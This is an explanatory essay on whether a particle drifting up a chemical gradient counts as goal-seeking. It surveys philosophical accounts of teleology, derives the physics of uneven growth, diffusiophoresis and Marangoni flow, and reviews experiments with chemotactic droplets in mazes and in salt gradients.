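# Can a particle that climbs a chemical gradient count as goal-seeking?

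## What is being asked when a particle is called goal-seeking?

Behaviour is goal-seeking, or goal-directed, when its proper explanation refers to an end towards which the system tends. Biologists routinely attribute goal-seeking to organisms, such as salmon returning to their home stream, falcons pursuing prey and bacteria swimming towards food. Engineers describe thermostats and homing missiles in the same way. The topic is part of teleology, the study of ends, goals and functions, and philosophers still disagree about what makes such an explanation proper.

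Some non-living things make that disagreement hard to avoid. Suppose a dish of still water contains a dissolved substance whose concentration rises steadily from left to right. A drop of liquid in the dish absorbs the substance over its whole surface and moves towards whichever side absorbs more. The right side absorbs more, so the drop creeps to the right. A bacterium that feeds on the substance will also tend to end up on the right, though by a more crooked route. Many people would say that the bacterium was seeking food and that the drop was only moving. We will call this idealised drop the absorbing particle.

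One reason to call only the bacterium goal-seeking is that it is alive. The geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky and his co-authors wrote in 1977 that purposefulness "does not exist in nonliving nature", a sentence Babcock (2023) quotes in *Teleology and function in non-living nature* in order to dispute it. Other people would point to the chemistry, which seems to fully explain the drop's behavior, or to the fact that food benefits the bacterium while the solute does nothing for the drop. These objections bear on different claims.

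### Three claims in one phrase

Someone who calls a thing goal-seeking may mean only that it behaves as if it had a goal. This as-if claim is only about visible movement, and it is plainly true of the absorbing particle. There may be nothing more to goal-seeking than this. In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, the philosopher of biology Okasha (2022) cites psychological studies which suggest that people have an inbuilt bias, present from a young age, towards seeing purpose where there is none. He raises the possibility that a firefly's mating display, a tadpole's metamorphosis and an immune system's production of T cells have nothing in common except the reaction they provoke in us. In that case, observers would be projecting goals onto nature.

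The stronger, explanatory claim is that the thing moves as it does because of where the movement tends to lead. The as-if claim can hold even when the matching explanation fails, as with a jumping spider of the genus *Portia*. The spider makes long detours to reach its prey, loses sight of it on the way, and appears to scan the ground and plan a route before it sets off. But experiments that Okasha reports show no planning. The spider follows a rule of thumb about horizontal lines in its field of vision, and the rule happens to produce the most direct route. It may still be right to say that the spider hunts, but a plan doesn't explain the detour. There is more doubt about the absorbing particle, because anyone who knows the uptake on each side can work out its next shift without mentioning the richest spot in the dish. That alone cannot settle the matter, because a sufficiently detailed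 account of the bacterium's chemistry might allow the same thing.

The ownership claim is that the goal belongs to the thing itself and not to a designer, a user or an onlooker. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, describes a contrast that has long framed the debate, between artefacts, which get their purpose from outside, and organisms, which appear to have theirs intrinsically. Its target explains a torpedo's course very well, yet one might well say that the target is the navy's. Not everyone accepts this contrast. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, sets out a family of theories that locate goal-directedness in a system's present organisation, whatever its history. On those theories, a machine that came together by accident could still have a goal, and a machine can have a goal that its maker never intended, as when a weapon's organisation directs it at innocent victims.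 The absorbing particle has no designer, so if it has a goal, that goal belongs either to the particle or to whoever is watching.

### Goals, functions and intentions

A goal is different from a function. Babcock recounts the philosopher Larry Wright's 1973 observation that a chair has a function but no goals, because it cannot act. Okasha similarly points out that it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is. Only behaviours, activities and processes can have goals.

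Even when a behaviour has both a goal and a biological function, the two can differ. Wright's example was freshwater plankton, which move up and down over the course of a day. He held that the goal is to keep the light around them roughly constant, as experiments with artificial lamps can show, while the function is to keep their oxygen supply constant. Okasha thinks Wright had the biology slightly wrong and that the benefit is more likely to be avoiding predators, but he agrees that the behaviour tracks one variable and that natural selection favoured it because of another that goes along with it. So the absorbing particle's drift has no biological function, but that alone does not rule out goal-seeking.

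A goal does not require a conscious intention either. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr kept a separate category for purposive behaviour that rests on planning. His example, in a talk recorded in 1997 (*Changing ideologies*), is a pride of lions that splits in two to surround its victim. He also counted a great deal of behaviour that involves no planning as goal-directed. Psychologists who study animals often use the term more narrowly. Okasha describes a test from the psychologist Anthony Dickinson in which a rat learns to press a lever for a reward, and the experimenter then makes the reward unattractive. If the rat goes on pressing, Dickinson classes the action as habit. By that standard an insect flying towards a light is not pursuing a goal, though Mayr and the philosopher Ernest Nagel would both have called its flight goal-directed. The question about bacteria and drops concerns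 the broader sense. Few people credit a bacterium with beliefs or wishes, so pointing out that a drop does not want anything does not distinguish it from a bacterium.

### Terms for describing the movement

A concentration gradient is a steady change in the amount of a dissolved substance from one place to another, like the one around a sugar lump in unstirred tea. Chemotaxis is movement directed by a chemical gradient. The standard example is a bacterium swimming towards food, but chemists also use the word more loosely for the movement of droplets. An attractor is a state or set of states that a system settles into from a range of starting conditions. For example, a pendulum with friction ends up hanging straight down however it starts swinging. Feedback occurs when the effect of a process changes that process, as when a heater warms a room and the warmth causes a thermostat to switch the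 heater off.

Attempts to define goal-seeking by behaviour rely mostly on two more terms, plasticity and persistence. The biologist Daniel McShea, whom Babcock quotes, defines plasticity as the tendency to find a particular trajectory "from a variety of different starting points". A torpedo is plastic if it heads for a ship from wherever the crew launches it. McShea defines persistence as the tendency to return to a trajectory after a disturbance. A torpedo is persistent if it turns back towards the ship after a current pushes it off course.

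Tugby defines plasticity and persistence a little differently from McShea, and the difference matters for a drop. His plasticity means reaching a given outcome from different starting positions or by alternative causal paths, which is close to McShea's. His persistence requires more than a return to course. The system must make compensatory changes, and a disturbance counts as one only if it would have prevented the outcome without those changes. If the absorbing particle is pushed sideways, it again takes up more on the richer side and drifts that way, so it would persist if returning to course were enough. But a torpedo swings its rudder to correct its course, while the particle responds to its new place in the gradient exactly as it responded to the old one. The definition leaves unclear whether that is a compensatory change, and much of the dispute about the particle depends on how one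 reads it.

### From falling rocks to programmes

Aristotle held that a full account of a natural thing often has to mention its end, later known as its final cause. Babcock argues that Aristotle, without a theory of gravity, had to explain falling rocks by saying it is in their nature to go down, and a rock with such a nature looks very much like a thing with a goal. Mayr (1992), in *The Idea of Teleology*, instead reads Aristotle as putting inanimate processes of this sort under what happens "by necessity" and keeping ends for the development and adaptation of living things. Babcock acknowledges that there are many interpretations.

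Once Newton's laws explain both the falling stone and the swinging pendulum, mentioning the place each is heading for seems to add nothing. Nagel accepted that the pendulum is not goal-directed relative to Newtonian theory, but wrote that before Newton it "might very well have counted as goal-directed". This is an uncomfortable concession, because the pendulum itself did not change when Newton published his laws in 1687.

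The new science, from Descartes onwards, is usually said to have got rid of final causes. Tugby, in *Teleology*, notes that some historians think this exaggerated, and Robert Boyle, who firmly believed in a mechanical universe, published a defence of final causes in 1688. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* gives Mayr's list of reasons why suspicion lasted: talk of goals seems to bring in a special life-force, to let the future cause the present, to compete with mechanical explanation, and to put minds where there are none. A later complaint is that such talk is untestable. The worry about the future causing the present is probably the easiest to answer. A knife can have the function of cutting, Tugby points out, even if it never cuts anything, and an event that never happens cannot cause anything. The same reply works for goals, since a salmon may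 swim towards a stream that has dried up.

Mayr wanted to keep talk of goals in biology but out of physics, so he distinguished two kinds of process that have an end point. Teleomatic processes reach theirs through natural law alone. They stop when some potential runs out, as when a hot iron cools to room temperature, or when they meet an obstacle, as when a stone hits the ground. Mayr remarks that a rainstorm also has an end point, when it stops raining, but this kind of end point is not a goal. Teleonomic processes owe their direction to a programme, which he defines as "coded or prearranged information" that controls a process and leads it towards a goal. (Colin Pittendrigh had coined the word teleonomic in 1958, with a looser meaning.) The programme is material and exists before the process starts, so nothing in the future has to cause it. In Mayr's view, feedback helps an organism reach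 a goal more precisely, but behaviour is goal-seeking because of the mechanism that initiates it.

Mayr's division makes the particle teleomatic, because its drift ends when it meets the wall or the gradient levels out, and no coded instructions guide it. The bacterium is teleonomic. Hulswit (1996), in *Teleology*, challenges the reasons for this classification. He objects that Mayr also calls teleonomic processes strictly causal and mechanistic, so "automatic" cannot be what distinguishes the stone. This seems right. Hulswit also says that a law of nature would fit Mayr's definition of a programme, but he reaches this conclusion by leaving out the words "coded or prearranged information", which Mayr needs. His counterexample of a runner who uses up all his strength in a race is weaker still, since Mayr says that teleomatic processes end by exhaustion or obstruction, not that every process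 ending that way is teleomatic.

Two other difficulties are more serious. Okasha argues that the genome reacts to its surroundings too much to be a fixed set of instructions, so the programme is at best a metaphor. Mayr also grants that biologists infer a programme from an organism's behaviour. Two things that behave alike in a dish then give the same evidence, and we need another way to tell which of them has the programme.

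### The cases an account has to sort

Six cases between them cover most of what is in dispute. The last column of the table applies Mayr's division to each.

| Case | What happens | Mayr's division |
|---|---|---|
| Falling rock | It drops to the ground by almost the only path open to it | Teleomatic |
| Marble in a bowl | It comes to rest at the bottom from any point on the side | Teleomatic |
| Thermostat | It switches a heater on and off and so holds a room near a set temperature | Artefact, an analogue only |
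| Homing torpedo | It corrects its course towards a ship | Artefact, an analogue only |
| Absorbing particle | It drifts towards the side where it takes up more solute | Teleomatic |
| Bacterium | It swims up a gradient of food | Teleonomic |

Nagel raised the marble as a difficulty for his own analysis because it appears to be both plastic and persistent. The thermostat and the torpedo became standard examples with cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of self-regulating machines.

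We don't know in advance which things are goal-directed, so it would be a mistake to judge each theory by how many cases it gets right. Okasha complains that Mayr and Nagel both assumed they already knew, a few problem cases aside, which phenomena were goal-directed. The rock comes closest to an agreed "no", but Babcock would allow even the rock a very small degree of goal-directedness.

Tugby proposes that a good theory of function should say what in the world makes functional claims true, roughly preserve ordinary usage, clarify what such claims explain, and leave room for malfunction. We can reasonably ask much the same of an account of goals. It should leave room for failure because a bacterium that never finds food was presumably still seeking it, so reaching a goal cannot be the test of goal-seeking.

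An account of goal-seeking should also exclude some things. If ending up somewhere were enough, a river would seek the ocean, as Mayr complained, and saying that a bacterium seeks food would tell us only that it got there. But an account should not exclude cases merely because they are embarrassing. Requiring the system to be alive does this unless something about being alive helps explain goal-seeking. Mayr's treatment of artefacts comes close to the same mistake. He once counted loaded dice as teleonomic and later demoted all human artefacts to mere analogues, yet he wrote in the same later paper that the origin of a programme is "quite irrelevant for its definition". A torpedo with a guidance computer carries coded instructions that existed before the launch, so it is hard to see why it should be excluded.

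Babcock uses a thought experiment to argue that a process can't be denied goals merely because it follows natural law. Suppose someone discovers a law that predicts the food-seeking of microbes almost perfectly. Microbes would then look more like falling rocks, but nobody would conclude that they had never been seeking food. Their behaviour would be less mysterious but otherwise unchanged. This counts against Nagel's remark about the pendulum. It is less of a problem for Mayr, who denies that having a programme depends on being unpredictable and accepts that programmes obey every law of physics. It does mean that we can't deny the absorbing particle a goal just because we understand it so well. Anyone who denies that the particle is goal-seeking has to identify something in the bacterium that the particle lacks and that helps explain how the bacterium moves.

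## How can a particle climb a gradient without steering?

The absorbing particle has no rudder, motor or sensor, yet its centre moves towards water where the chemical is more concentrated. Knowing what makes it move will help us judge whether it lacks something that a bacterium has.

At least three mechanisms can carry a small body up a concentration gradient, and they differ in what the solute does at the body's surface. Uneven growth depends on absorption, in which solute molecules cross the surface and become part of the body. Diffusiophoresis needs no uptake, only an attraction or repulsion between the solute and the surface. Marangoni flow acts on liquid drops through their surface tension, which a solute often changes by adsorbing, meaning that it gathers at the surface and stays outside.

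### Uneven growth

A spherical drop of radius R sits in water containing a solute, whose concentration we measure as a fraction of volume. Without the drop, the concentration in the water would be c_0 + αz, where z is the distance to the right of the drop's centre and α is the steepness of the gradient. The drop is mostly solute, at concentration c_in. The water touching it has a much lower concentration c_s, at which solute enters and leaves the drop at equal rates. For now, we assume c_s is the same all round the drop.

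Solute diffuses through the water at a rate set by its diffusion constant D. Once the pattern around the drop has settled, every small volume of water gains as much solute as it loses, which in mathematical terms means that ∇²c = 0. Let r be the distance from the drop's centre and θ the angle from the uphill direction, so that z = r cos θ. The solution that equals c_s at the surface and approaches the undisturbed gradient far away is

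c(r, θ) = c_0 + αr cos θ − (c_0 − c_s)R/r − αR³ cos θ/r².

At r = R the two terms containing α cancel and the rest adds up to c_s, as it should. The inward flux of solute is D times the slope of c at the surface:

inward flux = D[(c_0 − c_s)/R + 3α cos θ].

The undisturbed gradient contributes one α of the three. The drop adds the other two by keeping the concentration uniform around itself, which steepens the slope on the rich side and flattens it on the poor side.

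To advance by a small distance, the surface has to raise the solute in a thin shell of water from c_s to c_in, so it advances at a speed equal to the flux divided by c_in − c_s. The first part of the flux is the same in every direction and makes the drop grow (or shrink, if c_0 is below c_s):

dR/dt = D(c_0 − c_s)/[R(c_in − c_s)].

The second part varies as cos θ. A sphere that moves to the right at speed V without growing has a surface that advances outwards at V cos θ, which is the same pattern. So the drop's centre drifts at

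V = 3Dα/(c_in − c_s).

*Droplet Ripening in Concentration Gradients* (Weber, Lee and Jülicher, 2017) sets up the same diffusion problem to study how P granules, which are droplets of RNA and protein, collect at one end of a fertilised worm egg. Its printed drift speed is only a third as large because the last step averages the surface's advance over the sphere with each point weighted by cos θ. If a sphere moves a distance s, each point on its surface advances by s cos θ, so the weighted average is the mean of s cos² θ, which is s/3, a third of the true displacement. *Physics of Active Emulsions* (2018) notes the missing factor of 3, and *Physics of droplet regulation in biological cells* (Zwicker, Paulin and ter Burg, 2025) gives a formula that reduces to the one above when c_s is uniform.

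The drift is slow. A typical small molecule in water has a diffusion coefficient D of about 10⁻⁹ m²/s. If the volume fraction rises by 0.01 per millimetre and c_in − c_s is close to 1, the drift speed V is about 30 nanometres a second, or 0.1 millimetres an hour. An opposing current of the same speed would cancel it.

The drift is still detectable despite Brownian motion, the random jostling of the drop by water molecules. A drop of radius R in water of viscosity η has a diffusion constant of k_BT/(6πηR), where k_BT is the thermal energy. If the radius stays at 10 micrometres, jostling typically moves the drop about 13 micrometres up or down the gradient in an hour, while the drift moves it over 100. For about the first 50 seconds, jostling moves the drop farther than the drift does, so an observer who watched only that long could not tell which way it was drifting.

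If the drop starts in balance, with c_0 equal to c_s, it takes up solute on the right and loses it on the left at the same rate, so at first it moves without growing. As it enters richer water it swells, and in an hour its radius goes from 10 to about 60 micrometres. The absorbing particle, however, takes up solute over its whole surface. For a drop with a radius of 10 micrometres in this gradient, that requires c_0 − c_s to be greater than 3αR, which is 0.0003. The drop's left side then moves left while its right side moves right faster, so its centre shifts to the right but the drop still covers the place where it began.

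The growing drop becomes a particle that travels if we add the idealisation that it sheds volume evenly over its surface as fast as it gains volume on average. The even part of the growth then cancels, and the drift stays the same. From here on, "the absorbing particle" means a drop of this kind. It is less realistic than the growing drop, but it shows more clearly that uneven uptake alone can change where something is, which is the feature that matters for the comparison with a bacterium.

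The drop needs no fuel of its own, because the energy for its drift comes from the solution. A concentration difference stores free energy (energy available to do work), which runs down as solute moves from where it is plentiful to where it is scarce. If nothing renews the gradient, diffusion flattens it over a distance L in roughly L²/D, which is about 17 minutes for a millimetre and more than a day for a centimetre. For the gradient to last the hour in the example, either the dish must be wide or solute must be supplied at the rich end. Weber and colleagues assume that something maintains the gradient, such as sources and sinks or chemical reactions whose rates vary from place to place.

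If c_s is uniform and lower than c_in, the drop always drifts up the gradient. This holds even when the water contains so little solute that the whole drop is dissolving, because the drop dissolves more slowly on its richer side. The direction reverses if c_in is below c_s, as in a pocket of dilute liquid surrounded by a denser one. Such a pocket grows by losing solute to its surroundings, so it moves away from the richer side.

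The drift can also reverse if c_s varies from place to place. In the worm egg, a protein called Mex-5 regulates the droplets and is more abundant at one end. In Weber and colleagues' model, such a regulator binds to the droplet material and makes it more soluble, so c_s is higher where there is more regulator. If c_s rises steeply enough to the right, the drop gains more material on its left and moves left, even though the concentration of droplet material in the water is higher on the right. Zwicker and colleagues describe this as droplets drifting up gradients of supersaturation, the excess of the surrounding concentration over c_s. If the drop had a goal, it would have to be defined by this excess, not by the concentration alone.

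The three works disagree about how strongly the gradient in c_s affects a drop's drift. This matters when many drops share a gradient, because they keep the surrounding concentration close to c_s everywhere, making the gradients in concentration and c_s nearly equal. *Physics of Active Emulsions* predicts that each drop then drifts towards the region where drops are dissolving. The material still gathers at the opposite end, because the drops there survive and absorb what the others lose. In the formula of Zwicker and colleagues, the two gradients cancel and the drops hardly drift. On either account, it would be a mistake to conclude that the drops had travelled to the end where the material collected.

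### Diffusiophoresis

Diffusiophoresis is the movement of a particle through a liquid in which the concentration of a solute is uneven. *Local and global force balance for diffusiophoretic transport* (2019) derives this movement for an impermeable particle, so absorption cannot be the cause. The movement depends on a layer of liquid around the particle, often only a few molecules thick, in which the particle's surface attracts or repels the solute.

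*From Clarkia to Escherichia and Janus* (2013), an introduction to the physics of swimming bacteria and artificial swimmers, explains the case of an uncharged solute. If the particle's surface attracts the solute, solute molecules crowd into the layer of liquid next to it, more densely on the side where the solute is more concentrated. The attraction pulls the molecules towards the surface, and they pass that force on to the water, which raises the pressure in the layer above the pressure outside. The pressure rises most on the more concentrated side, so liquid in the layer flows along the surface towards the less concentrated side. Since no outside force holds the particle in place, it moves the other way, up the gradient.

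The chemical engineer John Anderson's formula for the resulting velocity is

v = (k_BT/η) K L ∇c,

where ∇c is the gradient in the number of solute molecules per unit volume. The length K measures how much solute the surface has gathered. It is the thickness of ordinary solution that would contain as many molecules as the surplus in the layer. The length L measures roughly how far the attraction reaches. Their product depends on the energy U(y) that a solute molecule has at a distance y from the surface:

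K L = ∫₀^∞ y[exp(−U(y)/k_BT) − 1] dy.

If the surface attracts the solute, U is negative, the bracket is positive and the particle climbs the gradient. Repulsion makes the bracket negative, so the particle descends. Repulsion requires no special force. If solute molecules of radius δ simply cannot overlap the surface, their centres stay at least δ away from it, and K L equals −δ²/2. In the same gradient as before, molecules with a radius of 0.3 nanometres would push a rigid particle down the gradient at about 16 nanometres a second, roughly half the speed at which the absorbing particle climbs.

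The flow around the particle determines its speed, which in Anderson's formula, as in the formula for uneven growth, does not depend on the particle's size. A simpler explanation gets the direction right but the speed badly wrong. It starts from the fact that a surface that attracts a solute has lower surface energy in richer solution. The particle is then treated as if it were sliding down a slope of surface energy, and its speed is calculated by dividing the force by the drag. The result contains the particle's radius where the correct formula contains L. For a particle of 10 micrometres and an L of about a tenth of a nanometre, the predicted speed is too high by a factor of tens of thousands.

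Adsorption in the strict sense, where solute sticks to the surface, can prevent the movement, because the surface has to hold the solute loosely enough for the layer to flow. *Effect of the interaction strength and anisotropy on the diffusio-phoresis* (2020) compares computer simulations with the theory and finds that a very strong attraction makes the solute less mobile, so it can no longer take part in the flow. *Studying polymer diffusiophoresis with Non-Equilibrium Molecular Dynamics* (2019) describes the extreme case, where tightly bound solute only makes the particle slightly larger.

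Anderson's formula also assumes that the layer is thin compared with the particle and that the water touching the surface does not slip along it. *Continuum-statistical dynamics of colloidal suspensions under kinematic reversibility* (2026) recovers his result for thin layers and extends it to layers of any thickness and to surfaces that allow slip. Going by the estimates in *From Clarkia to Escherichia and Janus*, slip on a water-repelling surface could raise the particle's speed about a hundredfold.

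Much of the experimental work concerns salts, and *Diffusiophoretic migration of colloidal particles in sucrose gradients* (2025) notes that researchers have studied neutral solutes much less. Pahlavan (2026) explains in *Diffusiophoretic transport of colloids and emulsions in complex environments* that a particle's velocity in a dilute salt solution is proportional to the gradient of the logarithm of the concentration. The particle therefore responds to relative changes, so a tenfold rise over a given distance produces the same drift whether the solution is weak or strong. This fails as the concentration approaches zero. Where salt concentration changes tenfold over 10 to 100 micrometres, typical speeds are 1 to 10 micrometres a second. That gradient is far steeper than the one in the worked example, but the resulting motion is visible.

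With uncharged solutes, a particle reverses direction if its surface chemistry changes so that it repels the solute instead of attracting it. With salts, two effects determine the direction. Positive and negative ions usually diffuse at different rates, which creates an electric field that drags a charged particle up or down the gradient, depending on the ions and the particle's charge. The pressure effect in the layer always pushes the particle up the gradient, at least in the simplest model. The direction depends on the sum of the two, and Pahlavan lists the type of salt, the acidity, the surface charge and the background concentration among the things that can reverse it. So a particle can climb a gradient of one salt and descend a gradient of another, and a little acid may be enough to reverse its direction.

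The energy again comes from the uneven solution. *Diffusiophoresis driven colloidal manipulation and shortcuts to adiabaticity* (2021) describes diffusiophoresis as an out-of-equilibrium phenomenon. The motion ends when the solute has spread out evenly. A plain particle in an imposed gradient consumes nothing. Some artificial swimmers make their own gradient by driving a reaction on one side of their surface, and their energy comes from the reacting chemicals.

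### Marangoni flow

Surface tension is the pull that a liquid surface exerts along itself. If the tension is higher at one end of the surface, the surface moves towards that end and drags the liquid next to it along, an effect called Marangoni flow.

Consider an oil drop under water, and let the solute be a surfactant, a soap-like substance that gathers at the boundary between oil and water and lowers its tension. More surfactant gathers on the drop's richer side, so the tension is higher on the poorer side. The surface streams towards the poorer side and pushes the water that way, and the drop moves in the opposite direction, up the gradient. The classical solution for a slow-moving spherical drop gives a speed of

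V = 2Rσ′/[3(2η + 3η_d)],

where σ′ is the change in tension per unit length along the gradient and η_d is the viscosity of the liquid inside the drop. Here, unlike in the other two mechanisms, a larger drop moves faster. Even a slight difference in tension has a large effect. With equal viscosities like that of water, a change of one millinewton per metre over a centimetre would drive a 10-micrometre drop at about 130 micrometres a second, thousands of times faster than uneven growth. Real drops may well be slower, because the flow sweeps surfactant towards the rear and changes the tension there.

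A solute that raises the tension, as many salts do at a clean water surface, sends a submerged drop down the gradient. Floating also reverses the direction, because the surface of the surrounding water pulls on the drop's edge, and pulls harder where the surface tension is higher. A floating drop therefore moves towards higher surface tension, usually away from surfactant, so a solute that attracts a submerged drop can repel a floating one.

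The energy may come from an imposed gradient, as in the other two mechanisms, or from the drop itself. Adachi, Kojima and Ikegami (2024), in *Spatiotemporal characterization of emergent behavior of self-propelled oil droplet*, studied floating oil drops that slowly dissolve. The dissolving oil lowers the surface tension of the water around the drop. When a chance unevenness makes the tension higher on one side, the drop moves that way, and it keeps moving while the tension recovers along the path behind it. The drop draws on chemical energy until it reaches equilibrium with the solution.

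Diffusiophoresis and Marangoni flow can act on the same drop at once. Diffusiophoresis begins with pressure differences inside the thin layer, and Marangoni flow with differences in tension along the boundary. In one set of experiments with charged drops that Pahlavan reviews, diffusiophoresis dominated. In another, with surfactant-covered oil drops in a salt gradient, the two competed, and some drops reversed direction at high salinity. An observer cannot identify the mechanism just by seeing a drop climb a gradient, or predict a drop's direction just from knowing that it absorbs or adsorbs a solute.

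### Is there a target anywhere in the mechanism?

In an imposed gradient, all three formulas depend only on local conditions and material properties, plus the drop's size in the Marangoni case. None contains the position of the richest spot or a concentration at which the particle should stop. If the gradient vanished, a 10-micrometre particle would come to rest in far less than a thousandth of a second, because at that size friction with the water overwhelms its momentum. The difference between the particle's two sides moves it directly, through a difference in growth, pressure or tension. No part of the particle detects that difference and then adjusts another part.

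Physicists sometimes describe such particles in psychological terms. Adachi and colleagues write that droplets "perceive the gradient concentration as input" and produce migration as output. This is harmless if it means only that the droplets' movement depends on the gradient, but a falling rock's movement depends on gravity in the same way. In the mechanism they describe, surface tension produces the movement, and perception would add nothing to its effect at any step.

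The floating drops do have feedback, since a drop's movement changes the tension around it, which keeps the drop moving. But this feedback sustains whichever direction the drop happened to take and doesn't return it to a preferred direction or place, so the feedback alone doesn't show that the drop has a target.

The best candidate for a target is c_s, the concentration at the surface of the growing drop, but the drop does not seek it. Growth is proportional to c_0 − c_s, a gap between an actual value and a fixed one, and engineers describe a thermostat in much the same way. However, c_s is the concentration at which molecules cross the surface equally in both directions, not a setting that one part of the drop stores and another part reads. The gap also does not steer the drop, because c_0 does not appear in the formula for V. A drop that sought c_s would turn back in water where c_0 was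 higher than c_s, but this one keeps climbing at the same speed. In the worked example, the drop starts in balance, and an hour later it is in water where c_0 exceeds c_s by about 0.001 and the gap is still widening.

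## What have experiments with droplets and active particles shown?

If the formulas for imposed gradients are right, a particle only follows the gradient where it is. Chemists have put real droplets in mazes, in gradients that fade or reverse, and between two sources of the same chemical. In each setting, following the local gradient might look much like heading for a goal.

A chemical can also affect movement without giving it a direction. In *Chemotaxis and chemokinesis of living and non-living objects*, Čejková, Holler and colleagues (2018) distinguish chemotaxis from chemokinesis, in which the chemical changes only the speed. One of their examples of chemokinesis is a grain of camphor on water, which spreads a film around itself and darts about for as long as it lasts. So a particle found near a chemical source may not have got there by chemotaxis.

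### Droplets in acidity gradients

In 2007, the chemist Martin Hanczyc and his colleagues put a droplet of oil containing oleic anhydride into alkaline water that also contained oleate, a soap. Water splits the anhydride at the droplet's surface into surfactants, which set off a Marangoni flow. The droplet moved away from its waste and into fresh solution. Čejková and colleagues call this a primitive form of chemotaxis, but in a uniform dish the droplet creates the gradient it follows.

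An imposed acidity gradient overrides the one that the droplet makes, according to BioMIP's *From chemotaxis towards soft robots*, a research project's account of the same system. *Self-preserving mechanisms in motile oil droplets* explains why the droplet then moves towards more alkaline water. The reaction runs faster on that side and makes more surfactant there, so the Marangoni flow propels the droplet that way. The choice of fuel doesn't seem critical, since *Droplets*, a review of such systems, reports both self-propulsion and chemotaxis in oil droplets that contained an unpurified mixture made from hydrogen cyanide.

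Lagzi, Soh and colleagues (2010), in *Maze Solving by Chemotactic Droplets*, used a droplet that moves the other way, towards acid. They filled a maze with potassium hydroxide solution, put a gel soaked in hydrochloric acid at the exit, and placed a one-microlitre droplet of mineral oil and a fatty acid at the entrance. According to a blog post on the experiment, *The Chemotactic Droplet*, the channels were one millimetre wide and the droplet moved at about one millimetre a second. The post says the droplet moves towards the acid because the fatty acid leaves it faster on the acidic side, which makes the surface tension uneven. Lagzi and colleagues report that the droplets found the shortest path through the maze.

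### What solves the maze?

A particle can follow a gradient through a maze much as it does along a straight channel, because the chemical has already spread through the maze. Once diffusion reaches a steady state, the concentration in a dead end is uniform, because any chemical that enters has no other way out. A particle at the mouth of a dead end has no slope to follow into it. If two routes join the same two points, the concentration changes by the same total amount along both, so the slope is steeper on the shorter one.

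Gandhi, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-making at a T-junction by gradient-sensing microscopic agents*, put uncoated plastic beads one micrometre across in a network of channels with three possible routes. The beads move by diffusiophoresis towards more concentrated lithium chloride. Most took the shortest route, but some took the longer ones. Beads with a polymer coating that prevents diffusiophoresis only jiggled about in the same channels, which rules out a current as the cause of the uncoated beads' movement.

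The beads divide between the branches of a junction in proportion to the gradients there. The gradient leads beads on either side of a dividing line through the junction into different branches. In the junction that Gandhi and colleagues simulated, 65 per cent of very small particles took the shorter branch. A particle whose radius was more than 35 per cent of the channel's width always took it, because the wall kept the particle's centre out of the strip of water that led to the longer branch. Larger particles therefore took the shorter branch more often, although they responded to the gradient in the same way.

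Simulated particles that imitated bacteria by alternating straight runs with random turns took the shorter branch only about half the time, no more often than particles that merely diffused. Another simulated strategy, modelled more closely on bacterial chemotaxis, did about as well as the beads. Taking the shortest route is therefore a poor test of goal-seeking, because a plain bead can match or beat a particle that moves more like a bacterium, and the salt gradient largely determined the beads' route.

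The droplets in Lagzi and colleagues' maze were much larger than these beads and stirred the water as they moved, so the steady pattern only approximates their surroundings. In *Towards Animate Droplets*, Forth, Malinowski and Volpe (2025) consider describing such droplets as sensing their surroundings and deciding on a direction, but acknowledge that one could just as easily argue that the droplets "simply follow a concentration gradient" within the maze's walls. Gandhi and colleagues' results favour this simpler description.

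### When the gradient fades, reverses or has two peaks

*Dynamics of Chemotactic Droplets in Salt Concentration Gradients* (Čejková, Novák and colleagues, 2014) reports the most varied tests of a single kind of droplet, made of decanol, an oily alcohol. The researchers put a five-microlitre droplet at one end of a shallow pool, 76 by 26 millimetres, that held one millilitre of sodium decanoate solution. The droplet wandered at random near its starting point. After a minute, they added 50 micromoles of table salt at the other end. The droplet kept wandering for a while, then crossed the pool in an almost straight line. When they added plain water instead of salt, the droplet did not respond.

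The droplets responded within minutes, far too soon for diffusion to have brought the salt to them, so moving water must have carried it. Čejková and colleagues used ink to show the flow. With no droplet in the pool, the salt spread evenly in all directions, but after they added a droplet, the salt streamed towards the decanol. Dissolved decanol lowers the surface tension around the droplet and sets the water moving. The droplet therefore helps create the gradient it later follows, in a way that the absorbing particle does not.

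The droplet moved across the pool when 10 to 50 micromoles of salt were added. Adding 5 had no effect, and adding 100 produced only a brief jerk towards the salt. Čejková and colleagues compare this with the amoeba *Dictyostelium*, which also follows moderate gradients of its attractant and loses its direction in very steep ones. This similarity doesn't show a common cause. In the droplet's case, very concentrated salt can force the surfactant out of solution, and the water near the salt sometimes turned cloudy.

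When the droplet reached where the salt had gone in, it returned to random local movement. Čejková and colleagues reversed the gradient by adding salt at alternate ends of the pool four times, about five minutes apart. The droplet crossed to the new source each time, although salt from the earlier additions was still in the water. Evidently it responds to differences in concentration rather than to a particular level. It also has no lasting tie to a place, since a new gradient drew it away from the spot it had just reached.

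A droplet midway between two salt sources, one of 50 micromoles and one of 10, moved towards the stronger. Because the sources were equally far away, the stronger one also produced the steeper concentration gradient at the droplet, so the experiment cannot show whether the droplet chose the better destination or followed the local gradient. A test with a weak source close by and a strong one far away would distinguish the two explanations. The formulas for imposed gradients predict that the droplet would move towards whichever source produces the steeper gradient at its position, even if that source has a lower peak concentration. The measured speeds also suggest this, since they fell with distance from the salt but did not depend systematically on the amount of salt.

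Čejková and colleagues list five similarities between their droplets and living chemotactic systems, including the ability to lie dormant and respond later. To demonstrate this, they enclosed salt in a ball of paraffin wax and heated it until the wax melted and released the salt, after which the droplet moved. The heat acted on the wax, not on the droplet, which moved as it does whenever salt reaches it.

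The mechanism is less certain than the behaviour. Čejková and colleagues estimate that the uneven surface tension could pull the droplet with a force of about 1.8 micronewtons, against a combined friction of about 0.24 micronewtons. These forces should balance when the droplet moves steadily, so the estimate is off by a factor of about seven. It supports their modest claim that surface tension is strong enough to move the droplet, but does not explain the direction. Salt slightly lowers the tension of the decanoate solution, and a floating droplet would normally move towards higher tension, away from the salt. They acknowledge that contact with the glass may also play a part.

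### Droplets that carry living cells

Hanczyc's group later used decanol droplets to carry cargo. In *Transport of Live Cells Under Sterile Conditions Using a Chemotactic Droplet*, Holler, Porcelli and colleagues (2018) tracked eight droplets without cargo in a dish 90 millimetres across. After they added salt, the droplets averaged about half a millimetre a second. That is about 16,000 times the speed of the absorbing particle in the worked example, but these droplets were millimetres wide and the gradients were far steeper.

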